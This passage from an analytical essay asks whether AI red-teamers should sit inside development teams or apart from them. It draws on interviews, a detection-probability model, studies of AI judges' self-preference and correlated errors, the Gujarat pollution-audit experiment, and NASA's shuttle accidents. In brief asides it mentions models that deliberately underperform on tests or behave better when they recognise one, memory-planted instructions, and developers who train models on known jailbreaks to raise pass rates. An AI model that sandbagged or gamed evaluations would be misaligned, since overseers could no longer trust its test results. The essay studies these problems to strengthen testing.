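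Folding testing into development teams gives it access to skilled engineers, who find more flaws. But a company could get skilled testers without merging the teams, by lending engineers to a separate testing team for a few months at a time or by paying testers as much as developers. If the same few experts both build and attack the model, they are likely to postpone the attacks when a deadline is close.

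Secrecy is a weaker reason, and Chen doesn't mention it in the quoted remarks. Companies want to limit who can use an unreleased model because it is valuable and may be dangerous. However, OpenAI has let outside organisations test models without their safety mitigations, under security controls. Under the same arrangement, it let some of them read the models' written reasoning, which can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. If outsiders can have such access, secrecy is a poor reason for a company to refuse it to its own staff in another department.

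Companies also fold testing into development teams to save money, since a separate team needs its own managers, tools and computing time. Constantin reported that OpenAI described dividing up its Preparedness work as streamlining before a stock market listing. An interviewee at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that firms trying to catch up with the market leaders think of security simply as avoiding mistakes. The savings improve detection only if the company spends them on more testing.

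### Control of bad news

Embedding testers in a development team gives the head of development the chance to manage what they report, though no company says it embeds them for that reason. Interviews by Ren and colleagues give some idea of how such pressure feels to those under it.

Of the 17 people, five were red teamers inside companies, three were engineers who also worked as red teamers, two worked for outsourcing firms, five were university researchers, one was a product manager and one was an outside expert in risk management. At several of their organisations, the same people or units handled both attacks and repairs. One internal red teamer planned attacks, ran them and wrote up suggested improvements for other departments. An engineer on an app for trying on clothes and make-up said colleagues divided the system among themselves, attacked it, and worked out where and how to fix it.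 Ren and colleagues attribute this merging of roles to limited resources, pressure for efficiency and the need for continuous adaptation, though only the last has much to do with finding more faults.

Resistance, one of three categories in one account of the obstacles to red teaming, arises when a finding would force a big change. One tester's team attacked a weather forecasting system and invented reports of weather disasters, with some entertaining touches. Managers at first thought the reports might work as social media promotion. The team also got in through a backdoor and paused the sensors that fed the AI, exploiting a flaw in the architecture that the defenders, or blue team, could not repair. The managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win", the tester said. On another project, a boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that letting the defenders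 win would avoid trouble later.

Inertia means that the way an organisation has set up testing causes it to find little, so the system merely looks safe. One researcher said that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to search in the same ways the developers would. Elsewhere, a manager assumed that engineers would have fixed any attack already documented online, and told testers to skip those attacks and use their imagination. This is risky because fixes fail and old attacks sometimes work again on new versions.

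Ren and colleagues use "mediocrity" to mean doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. At a social media company, a team of four divided up a list of banned keywords and watched for them in AI-written comments. The interviewee there said the team's discussions never went beyond the list. The e-commerce employee said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, since regulators would go after the worst.

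These accounts come from a small group that Ren and colleagues recruited through social networks and referrals from participants, so the sample may lean towards people with notable experiences to report. The participants' average age was 26, more than half had under a year of experience, and all worked in China, many on consumer products. Nobody checked their accounts against test reports or counted the faults that each kind of team missed. The interviews are good evidence that such pressure exists, but they can't show how common it is or whether it is worse for embedded testers.

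They even give some reason to doubt that it is. Both of the people whom managers pushed to let the defenders win worked for outsourcing firms, outside the development team. An outsourced tester whose next contract depends on keeping the client happy has much the same motive to stop looking for problems as an employee whose boss is responsible for the release date.

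## How does a tester's position change what gets caught?

A company catches a serious problem in time only if the tests reach the part of the system where the problem lies, the testers notice it, they report it at its true severity, and someone acts on the report before release. If the chances of these four steps, in order, are s, d, r and a, the chance of catching the problem is s × d × r × a.

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so d is the chance that testers notice a problem their tests have reached, and a is the chance that someone acts on a problem the testers have rated honestly. In 1981 DeAngelo defined audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, describes this as one of the two most cited definitions. It covers d and r, but AI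 testing needs the other two factors as well, because testers may not choose what they test and seldom make the release decision.

The table uses invented figures to show how the arithmetic works.

| Testers' position | s | d | r | a | Found (s × d) | Caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Separate but cut off | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
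| Separate, with access and authority | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

In this example, the cut-off testers examine slightly more than the embedded ones but understand less of what they see, so they find 35% of the serious problems instead of 42%. However, out of 100 serious problems, the cut-off testers would report about 33 as serious and the embedded testers about 25. The chief executive might well conclude that the move had improved detection, although her testers were finding fewer serious problems and her company was stopping fewer before release.

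Most of the advantage of the best arrangement comes from reporting. If the embedded testers rated problems as honestly as the separate ones, the company would catch 36% in time instead of 23%. But it is hard to get honest ratings from people whose boss is responsible for the release date. The ranking also depends on the figures, since the cut-off team would do slightly better than the embedded one if people acted on 70% of its reports instead of 60%.

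The formula is a simplification because it counts a problem rated "medium" as lost, though the fix owner may repair it anyway, and leaves out false alarms.

### Testers close to developers

Testers who work beside developers tend to pick up their assumptions. If everyone on the team believes that users will only type text, nobody attacks the model with a picture, and s falls. If everyone believes that a certain odd reply is harmless, a tester can see a failure without recognising it, and d falls. *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), which the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) publishes for its entry-level certificate, says the main reason for independent testing is that people with different backgrounds and biases recognise different kinds of failure. It adds that independence does not replace familiarity, since developers can efficiently find many defects in their own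 code.

Testers who move to another department keep any assumptions they brought from elsewhere. In an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986, 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same missile-defence program without communicating. Their programs failed on the same inputs clearly more often than chance would explain, as Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) recount in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in certain geometric calculations. A separate red team that trained in the same laboratories as the developers may similarly miss the same problems they do.

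People are also reluctant to find fault with their own work, a bias that experimenters have studied in auditors. An embedded tester who writes no product code has less to defend than a developer. But if she has already agreed that a filter was good enough, a failure in a later test would show that she had been wrong, so she may be quick to dismiss an ambiguous result.

Deadline pressure mostly lowers s, because testers drop the slowest attacks first. Separate testers escape this only if they control their own timetable.

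Softened ratings lower r. As with the email chatbot, there is nearly always a respectable argument for the milder rating. ISTQB notes that people tend to blame the bearer of bad news, and sensibly advises testers to present findings constructively. But a tester who depends on the goodwill of the people she is criticising may find it hard to tell whether she is being tactful or underrating the problem. Developers are also sometimes right that a rating is too high. A separate tester who loses nothing by exaggerating may overrate everything, which lowers a because people stop listening.

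Closeness also lets developers learn the tests. If they know which 40 jailbreaks the red team always tries, they can train the model to refuse those 40. The pass rate then rises while the tests find fewer of the remaining problems. ISTQB's principle that "tests wear out" describes a milder form of this, in which repeated tests gradually stop finding new defects even if nobody is gaming them. Old tests still show whether a repaired fault has come back, but testers need fresh attacks or held-out tests to find new faults.

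### Testers far from developers

Testers who work at a distance from developers can miss flaws because they have less access to information about the system. A tester who doesn't know that a chatbot keeps a memory between conversations won't think of planting an instruction on Monday that takes effect on Friday. According to the Defense Science Board, the US Missile Defense Agency and its predecessors tried red teams with different degrees of developer contact over almost two decades. Some teams had little contact with the developers and imagined what countermeasures an enemy might build, but their work had little effect on the programme. Other teams looked for weaknesses in the actual system, which required a continuous and detailed exchange of information with its developers. The board's impression was that this kind of red teaming had been difficult to achieve and sustain, despite good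 intentions.

Ignorance of the design can occasionally be useful. One of the agency's programmes recruited about half a dozen young officers and civil servants at a time, with recent engineering degrees and no special knowledge of missile defence, and gave them no classified information. They used ordinary machine tools and commercial electronics to design countermeasures and often built them, and several worked in flight tests. Novices suited the programme because the agency wanted to know what a fairly unsophisticated enemy could do. An AI company could use similar outsiders to learn what people without inside knowledge can do through a chat window. But the board could not tell whether the novices' successes had much impact on the missile defence programme, so in the formula's terms their d was respectable but their a may have been very low.

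Distant testers also tend to arrive late, when repairs are expensive. Staff from the US Joint Forces Command told the board that they wanted red teams to start before large sums "(and therefore egos / careers)" were committed to a concept. But the board also saw a danger in starting too early and too harshly, since a red team can kill a promising idea before anyone can fix it.

Testers with low standing have less influence, even when their findings are good. ISTQB lists the usual complaints about independent testers: they become isolated, their relations with developers turn hostile, and people see them as a bottleneck and blame them for delays. But testers can work outside a programme without having low standing. The board thought that a 1998 commission on the missile threat to the United States had perhaps the greatest effect of any outside red team effort on the management of missile defence.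 Its members, like the young engineers, worked outside the programme, but Congress had created the commission and a former secretary of defense, Donald Rumsfeld, chaired it.

Testers who leave the developers' chain of command usually join another one. A policy or communications department, such as the one that took in Google's responsibility team, may prefer a vague report to a precise one, which lowers r. It can also lower s by deciding what the testers attack. The US military billed its 2002 exercise Millennium Challenge as an experiment in which the opposing force would have some free play, but according to the Defense Science Board, the organisers orchestrated events in a way that precluded free play. Such control can keep a red team from making a finding that someone would otherwise need to soften. The board adds that a red team can also compromise its own independence by trying to work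 out what its sponsor really wants to hear.

Separating testers from developers could also increase the number of problems, which the formula leaves out because it gives only the chance of catching each one. ISTQB warns that developers may lose their sense of responsibility for quality when somebody else does the testing. With the invented figures, a system with 100 serious problems would be released with about 77 of them under embedded testing and 58 under separate testing with access and authority. If developers became careless under separate testing and left 133 serious problems instead of 100, about 77 would escape again, and the company would have gained nothing. Whether developers become that much more careless is an empirical question, but anyone counting only what testers catch would overlook the effect.

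The US Air Force's red team tried to get the benefits of both positions. It was independent of the project offices, with its own money and authority for analyses and field tests, but it also worked with the developers on improvements. One measure of its success was whether its data had changed a development plan or a purchase. In one case, the Air Force limited initial production and got a better product through a later upgrade. This arrangement is close to the best one in the table, but the Defense Science Board relied on the red team's own account and did not report how many problems the team missed.

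### AI models that test AI models

Companies increasingly use AI models to attack other models or to judge whether their answers are acceptable. A model that tests itself or a closely related model may miss failures, because the same training that caused a mistake can also lead the tester to accept it.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to write short programs from written task descriptions. They kept faulty programs whose faults were fairly hard to expose, and asked the model that wrote each one to write tests. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when the model wrote them in the same session, after the faulty code, and 25% when it wrote them in a fresh session, seeing only the task description.

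The experiment also separates two steps that resemble s and d. A test triggers a fault if it makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one. It detects the fault only if its expected output is also correct. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults but detected the most. A model that had seen the code could aim its tests at the faulty part and then record the faulty output as the correct answer. Extra effort didn't help much. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests when it had to question its own test suite, but still detected fewer faults than when it worked from the description.

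The same model wrote the tests in both conditions, so the improvement came from changing what it had seen. This complicates the case for giving testers access. It suggests that testers should write down what a system ought to do before they study how it works, which may apply to people as well. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey of such tools, describes a related problem. Filtering out every test that the current code fails can discard the tests that expose its defects.

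A model may also be less likely to correct an error when it appears as the model's own. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed wrong statements, some as simple as one plus one making three, either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier answer. Across 14 models that do not reason at length before answering, the correction rate was on average 64.5% lower when the error appeared as the model's own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, so the models had the knowledge to correct it but did not use it. Models trained to reason before answering showed little or no gap.

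That is encouraging, since reasoning models are now the more likely testers. But Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When he showed these to the models as somebody else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Some of the rest may be errors that the models could not recognise, whoever they were attributed to. If so, a fresh copy of the same model would catch only a few of them.

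Researchers have found a similar pattern when models grade answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used pass-or-fail criteria that a computer could check, such as whether a text contained commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some judge models were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if it was their own. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook its own failures as those of unrelated models, but it judged 97% of the criteria correctly, so the ratio compares small numbers of mistakes. Judges also favoured models from their own family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports signs of the same preference among models that judge image descriptions.

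In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) attribute most of this self-preference to uncertainty about hard questions rather than vanity. They took questions that a judge had got wrong and replaced its wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. The judge often preferred that one too. When they repeated four earlier studies, uncertainty accounted on average for 89.6% of the self-preference they measured. Some bias remained, but its size is unsettled because Pombal and colleagues say that they controlled for difficulty and still found self-preference.

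A judge may miss a failure because it favours whoever wrote the answer or because it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Hiding who wrote the answer might cure favouritism, but it does not help with the second problem, which calls for a reference answer, a computer check, or a tester with different knowledge.

A model from another company may add less new knowledge to testing than one would hope. Two testers who each find half of the serious problems will together find 75% of them if their misses are unrelated, but only 50% if they miss the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more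 accurate models. Models used as judges tended to overrate weaker models, especially related ones, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

The overlap shows up in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Ron and colleagues repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI coding agents and kept 48 working programs. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed on the same test case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the agents made the same geometric mistake, across different companies' tools and programming languages.

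Researchers disagree about whether the overlap is growing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) supports Kim and colleagues' finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes. But *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that, among twelve models solving programming problems, the stronger ones had less correlated failures. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, and answering quiz questions or writing small programs is quite different from attacking a frontier model.

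Several testers can be worth having even if they aren't fully independent. When Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. But voting works badly when most of the voters share a mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, though some of the lone correct answers were probably lucky guesses. A red team doesn't need a majority, because if only one model finds an attack, a person can run it again to see whether it works. A company that uses AI testers should therefore check each one's findings separately instead of asking the group whether the system is safe.

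## What do experiments outside AI show about independent testers?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that moves an AI company's testers to a different boss and measures how many problems they then miss. The nearest evidence comes from factories, software projects and psychology laboratories. Catching a problem takes four steps: reaching it, noticing it, reporting it honestly and getting someone to act. Most of these studies measure only one or two of them. The evidence is strongest on honest reporting, where a large field experiment found a big improvement. The studies of whether independent testers notice more problems are small, and their results conflict.

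### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee. As safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off a firm that filed false readings.

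In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that regulators, auditors and factories all thought the audits were unreliable. Factories that reported their audit fee paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

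Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, which they picked at random. The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010 and made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. The fee came from a central pool instead of the plant. In the first year it was a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the auditor reported.
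3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

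Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning those plants' auditors, to compare the auditors' reports with actual emissions. For dust in chimney smoke, auditors under the old system reported 93% of readings as within the legal limit, while the back-checkers found 59% above it. The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, where they would look compliant but not too good. The table gives the share of dust readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

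| Plants | Auditors' readings | Back-checkers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced this by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

Several audit firms in Gujarat worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm tended to report more pollution at the plants in the reformed system, so it is unlikely that the reform worked simply by attracting more honest auditors. The same firms became more truthful when their terms of work changed, which suggests that a company worried about softened ratings may be able to fix them by changing its testers' terms of work, without finding braver people.

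The experiment mainly measures whether auditors reported honestly, because they knew where to look and their instruments detected any problems. The reform probably improved coverage too, since auditors who make up a reading have skipped the test.

The experiment made several changes at once, so it does not show what independence achieves by itself. Random assignment and central payment made the auditors more independent of the plants, but the back-checks and accuracy bonus supervised and rewarded them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, plants that could still choose their auditor would shop for a lenient one, even if the money came from a central pool. Random assignment would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor if nobody checked the readings.

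Some evidence suggests that checking mattered in its own right. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary), interrupting a downward trend. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a recent back-check at one of them. The researchers did not randomise either of these, so this evidence is weaker than the main result. Duflo and colleagues also cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely. An AI company that moved its testers to another department but had nobody recheck their ratings would be copying at most half of the Gujarat reform.

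A separate survey, about six months after the last audit visits, found that the reformed plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, that is about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. The estimate is sensitive to a few very dirty plants under the old system. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

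The Gujarat experiment bears on the worry that developers become careless when somebody else does the testing. The factories became cleaner, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn how much they polluted. But nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The way the regulator penalised plants would explain this. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity fewer than 10% of the time when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but more than 70% of the time when a plant exceeded it tenfold. The factories cleaned up where an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty. AI developers may likewise take more care if a serious finding reliably delays a release, but not if they expect to negotiate.

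How far the result applies to AI depends on whether anyone can check the tester's work. In Gujarat, a back-checker could repeat a reading at the same outlet with the same kind of instrument. Similarly, an AI company can have a second person rerun a reported attack and rate its severity without seeing the first rating. A report that the testers found nothing is harder to check, because there is no attack to rerun. The company could pay another team to search again, or plant faults and count how many the testers find, much as Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team trains models with hidden faults.

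Even honest auditors could not report on the roughly 30% of plants that submitted no audit in a given year, and the reform did not clearly change that share. Ordinary audit visits were also by appointment, so a plant could run its filters harder that day. AI testers have both problems, since developers may not give them every version of a model and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

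Anthropic chose Accenture as its evaluator and pays it directly, as in the old Gujarat system. Anthropic says it hopes to move to pooled or government money, which would bring the arrangement closer to the reformed system. The comparison is a little unfair to Accenture, which has a reputation to protect and a far larger budget than a small audit firm that sells reports for less than the cost of the measurements. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation gives auditors better incentives in markets with a few large firms, but add that recent American experience suggests reputation is not enough without oversight.

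The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues very tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300. Their measurements covered only two years, and they warn that the effect could fade if, for example, back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

### Bias that people do not notice

A tester who agrees with her boss that a flaw is only "medium" may be sincere, unlike an auditor in Gujarat who invented a dust reading and presumably knew it was false. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) offer a theory, which they call moral seduction, of how accountants can sincerely make biased judgments. They argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. They developed the theory to explain a series of American financial scandals, so it is an interpretation of events and not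 a test.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested part of the idea in experiments with people affiliated with someone who had a stake in the answer. They compared what participants stated publicly with what they judged privately, and found bias in both. If participants had only been telling their side what it wanted to hear, their private judgements should have been more accurate, particularly when they had a clear incentive to be objective. Moore and colleagues conclude that the participants believed their own biased assessments.

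This makes it harder to separate noticing a problem from reporting it honestly. A tester who has come to see a failure as the developers see it may never form the severe judgement that she would need courage to report. A protected channel for complaints or an instruction to be candid would not help much, because she sees nothing to complain about. A company would have to change whom she works for, or ask for a second opinion from someone without the same ties.

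This can be true even though better incentives made auditors in Gujarat much more truthful. Duflo and colleagues describe their reform as a test of whether such ties can survive a change in how the market works, but it cut the tie between auditor and factory as well as rewarding accuracy. The participants in the experiments kept their affiliation and only gained a reason to be objective. A dust reading also leaves little room for interpretation, so incentives may work better on measurements than on matters of opinion.

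AI testing involves both measurement and opinion. How often an attack succeeds is a measurement, which a second tester can repeat. Whether one success in ten makes a flaw "high" or "medium" severity is a matter of opinion, and the experiments suggest that an embedded tester's opinion will lean towards the developers without her noticing. They don't show how large this bias would be at an AI company. People in an experiment have only a slight connection with their side, which suggests that testers with real jobs and friendships at the company would be more biased. But testers also have training and professional pride that the participants lack, which might reduce the bias.

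Credit rating agencies provide a comparison inside a single company, which is closer to the position of separate testers. Griffin and Tang (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans and other debts that banks sell to investors. The agency had a business-oriented team that issued ratings and an internal surveillance team. The surveillance team's judgements were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. This suggests that separation within a company can make a difference. However, nobody assigned staff or securities to the teams at random, and a surveillance team may have better information because it looks later.

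Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This again concerns honest reporting, and it suggests that the amount of money at stake matters as well as who pays.

### Independent checks on software

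*Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation* (Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, 1999) is the study closest to the building of AI systems. NASA's Langley Research Center funded it to find out whether a US Army method for independent checking worked. Two groups separately designed, wrote and tested a program from identical requirements, but only one had an independent team checking its work. The researchers recorded the faults that each group found and removed in every phase of development.

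One of the researchers later summarised the results in *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000). The group with independent checkers found errors a phase earlier and needed half the effort to remove them. Its program also worked more correctly and had better documentation. Arthur and Nance attribute this to the checkers, who kept insisting that the developers deal with anomalies. An earlier report on the study, *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), describes the program as substantially more robust.

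A common rule of thumb is that the cost of correcting a software error roughly doubles with each phase that passes before it is fixed. A mistake in the requirements could therefore cost 16 to 32 times as much to fix once the software is in use. Page applied this rule to NASA's satellite software in *Methodology Evaluation*, and Page's own records often showed the cost close to doubling with each phase.

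The 1999 study's weakness is that it had only two groups. If one had better programmers by chance, the results would look much the same. Counting many faults in each group does not solve this problem, because they all come from the same few people. *A Study and Project-Based Evaluation of the Software Engineering Evaluation System (SEES)* (1997), a Virginia Tech report on what appears to be the same project, calls the work a quasi-experiment and presents it as a trial run for a more expensive true experiment.

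It is also unclear whether independence made the difference. Arthur and Nance note that both groups checked their software and only one group's checks were independent, but an independent team probably also means more people looking for faults. The same number of extra testers inside the development team might have done as well. Arthur and Nance are also advocates of independence, and in their paper's subtitle they call checking without it "a recipe for failure".

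Page's project at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had already tried independent checking on working software. Its engineers added an independent team to two projects that began in October 1979, both to write ground software for supporting satellites. The team's work came to about 15% of the development effort. The engineers compared these projects with two similar ones from the previous year and set seven measures of success. For example, they wanted to halve the share of errors found after acceptance testing began and cut the relative cost of correcting them by 20% to 25%.

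*A practical experience with independent verification and validation* reports that independent checking neither helped the overall process nor improved the product in these cases. The comparison was not meaningfully larger than the 1999 one, with two projects on each side and no random assignment. Work was also disrupted by slipped launches and computers that typically failed every six to eight hours. But the developers were professionals with real deadlines, and they had numerical targets for judging the result, so this study deserves at least as much weight as the more encouraging one.

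The two results may differ because the developers differed in how well they knew the work. Technical staff on Goddard's projects of this kind had on average more than eight years of professional experience, including about four with the same sort of software. An independent team may add little to a group with that much experience, and more to a group in a university department working from unfamiliar requirements. This is a guess based on only four projects and two groups, but if it is right, AI companies have some reason to expect a benefit from independent testers, because nobody has long experience with the abilities of a model that has just finished training.

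Independent checking may also save more money when it starts early. Arthur and Nance cite an older study by Radatz (1981), which estimated how much of the cost of independent checking a project recovers through cheaper repairs. Projects that started the checks when coding began recovered 20% to 28% of the cost, while those that started with the requirements recovered 92% to 180%. An AI company whose separate testers see only the finished model could lose most of this benefit.

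These studies measure how early people notice faults and how much it costs to remove them. They are less informative about adversarial testing, because an AI model has no complete specification to check it against and many of its worst failures are things nobody thought to forbid.

Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, had far more data, from Microsoft's Windows Vista operating system, but they asked a different question. They measured the complexity of the organisation behind each binary, one of the compiled files that make up the system, and used those measures to predict which binaries were prone to fail. The organisational measures were significantly better at avoiding false alarms and at finding the binaries that did fail than the usual technical measures, such as the amount of code changed, code complexity, test coverage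 and the number of bugs found before release.

The study shows that how a company organises its work is related to where its software fails. It did not compare independent testers with embedded ones, so it should not count as evidence for either. It also covers only one product and cannot show that the organisation caused the failures, since the most difficult parts of a system may need the most people. AI testers can use the finding to decide what to cover. A red team that cannot attack everything might start with the features whose development was organised in the most complicated way, and it should be wary of assuming that a feature with few known bugs is safe.

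### Critics who are only doing their job

A company that creates a red team appoints people to disagree with its developers. Psychologists have studied whether appointed critics improve a group's decisions. In devil's advocacy, the critic argues against a proposal. In dialectical inquiry, the critic also puts forward an opposing proposal. Charles Schwenk pooled experiments on both methods in a 1990 meta-analysis. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, a later paper by Valacich and Schwenk, summarises the research as showing that both methods improve a group's performance compared with expert advice that nobody challenges.

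A sincere critic may be even better than an assigned one. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups in which one person really disagreed with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. The devil's advocate groups either knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate privately disagreed with it, or did not know either way. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than all three. Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates made the same arguments, so the difference lay in how people responded to them. An earlier study had found that a devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more reasons for the view they already held.

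The most awkward result for red teams is that an advocate's arguments still had less effect when the group knew that the advocate believed the position but had been assigned to argue it. Developers may similarly discount a red team's warning because producing warnings is the team's job. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Nemeth argues that organisations like devil's advocates because they hope to get the benefits of dissent without the conflict and dislike it brings.

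These experiments measure how groups respond to criticism, so they are mostly relevant to whether anyone acts on a tester's finding. They probably apply less to a working attack than to an argument. A tester's sincerity hardly matters if she can make the email chatbot forward private mail while the head of development watches. It matters more when the evidence is open to interpretation, as when Anthropic's Stress-Testing team disputes the reasoning in a safety report. A company might get more from that kind of review by choosing people who already doubt the argument than by telling a believer to attack it.

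The effect of dissent is also easy to confuse with the effect of knowledge. In some experiments on group decisions, the dissenter had all the relevant facts while the other members had only some, so those groups may have gained from the extra facts rather than the disagreement. A red team needs good access to the model to bring extra facts as well as disagreement.

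## What happened when other institutions separated testing from building?

NASA, the Pentagon, large banks and Boeing have all moved the people who check a system closer to its builders or further from them, with lives or billions of dollars at stake. Unlike the controlled studies, these cases involve real careers, deadlines and budgets. But nobody assigned the changes at random, so the cases are more useful for showing how checks fail than for measuring how much separation helps.

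### NASA before the Challenger accident

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber seal, called an O-ring, in a joint of one of the booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident titled a chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program".

NASA had safety staff, but many worked for the people they were supposed to check. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety offices reported to the supervisors who prepared shuttles for launch. The chief engineer in Washington was responsible for safety overall and had a staff of 20. One spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability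 and quality, and another spent a tenth.

NASA's own records contained the warning. On the first nine flights, engineers had found one O-ring anomaly in this type of joint. From the tenth flight to Challenger's last, the twenty-fifth, more than half of the flights had one, but nobody analysed the trend. Marshall's head of reliability and quality later said that if his staff had assembled the figures properly, "the data just jumps off the page at you". Most of the problem reports also implied that the joint had a working backup seal, although NASA had classed it since 1982 as lacking one. Nobody invited a safety engineer to the teleconference in which Marshall and the booster's maker, Thiokol, discussed the joint the day before the launch.

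The reporting lines were only part of the problem. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring its centres to report flight safety problems to the managers of the whole shuttle programme. The head of safety at the Johnson Space Center had submitted that change himself, to streamline the system. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that Congress created after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, also missed the danger. The commission found no sign that the panel had ever examined the joint. The panel was fairly independent, but with at most nine members and a very broad remit, it could examine only a small part of the shuttle.

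The shuttle's software had better checks. In an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman described a verification group that was separate from the programmers. It took an adversarial attitude and tested the software as a customer would. The group had found unexpected errors only about six times in the history of the programme, and staff studied the origin of each one. Feynman thought far more highly of these checks than of how managers judged the risks of the engines and boosters. Because both groups worked on the same vehicle, the contrast is some evidence that separate testing helped, but engineers can run software thousands of times on the ground and cannot do that with a booster. NASA's later programme of independent software verification also built on the idea of separating testers from programmers.

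### From Challenger to Columbia

The commission asked for a safety office independent of the shuttle programme, with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA replied that it had set one up under a new associate administrator who reported to the head of the agency.

In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing seven more astronauts. Insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in *Report Volume I* (2003) that the reform had changed little below headquarters. The new office never received direct authority, and each space flight centre kept its own safety organisation. The shuttle programme paid these organisations for their services, so its managers decided how much safety work to "buy". At Johnson, one official held four posts across the centre, the programme and headquarters, so the independent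 assessment he was supposed to give before each launch covered his own activities.

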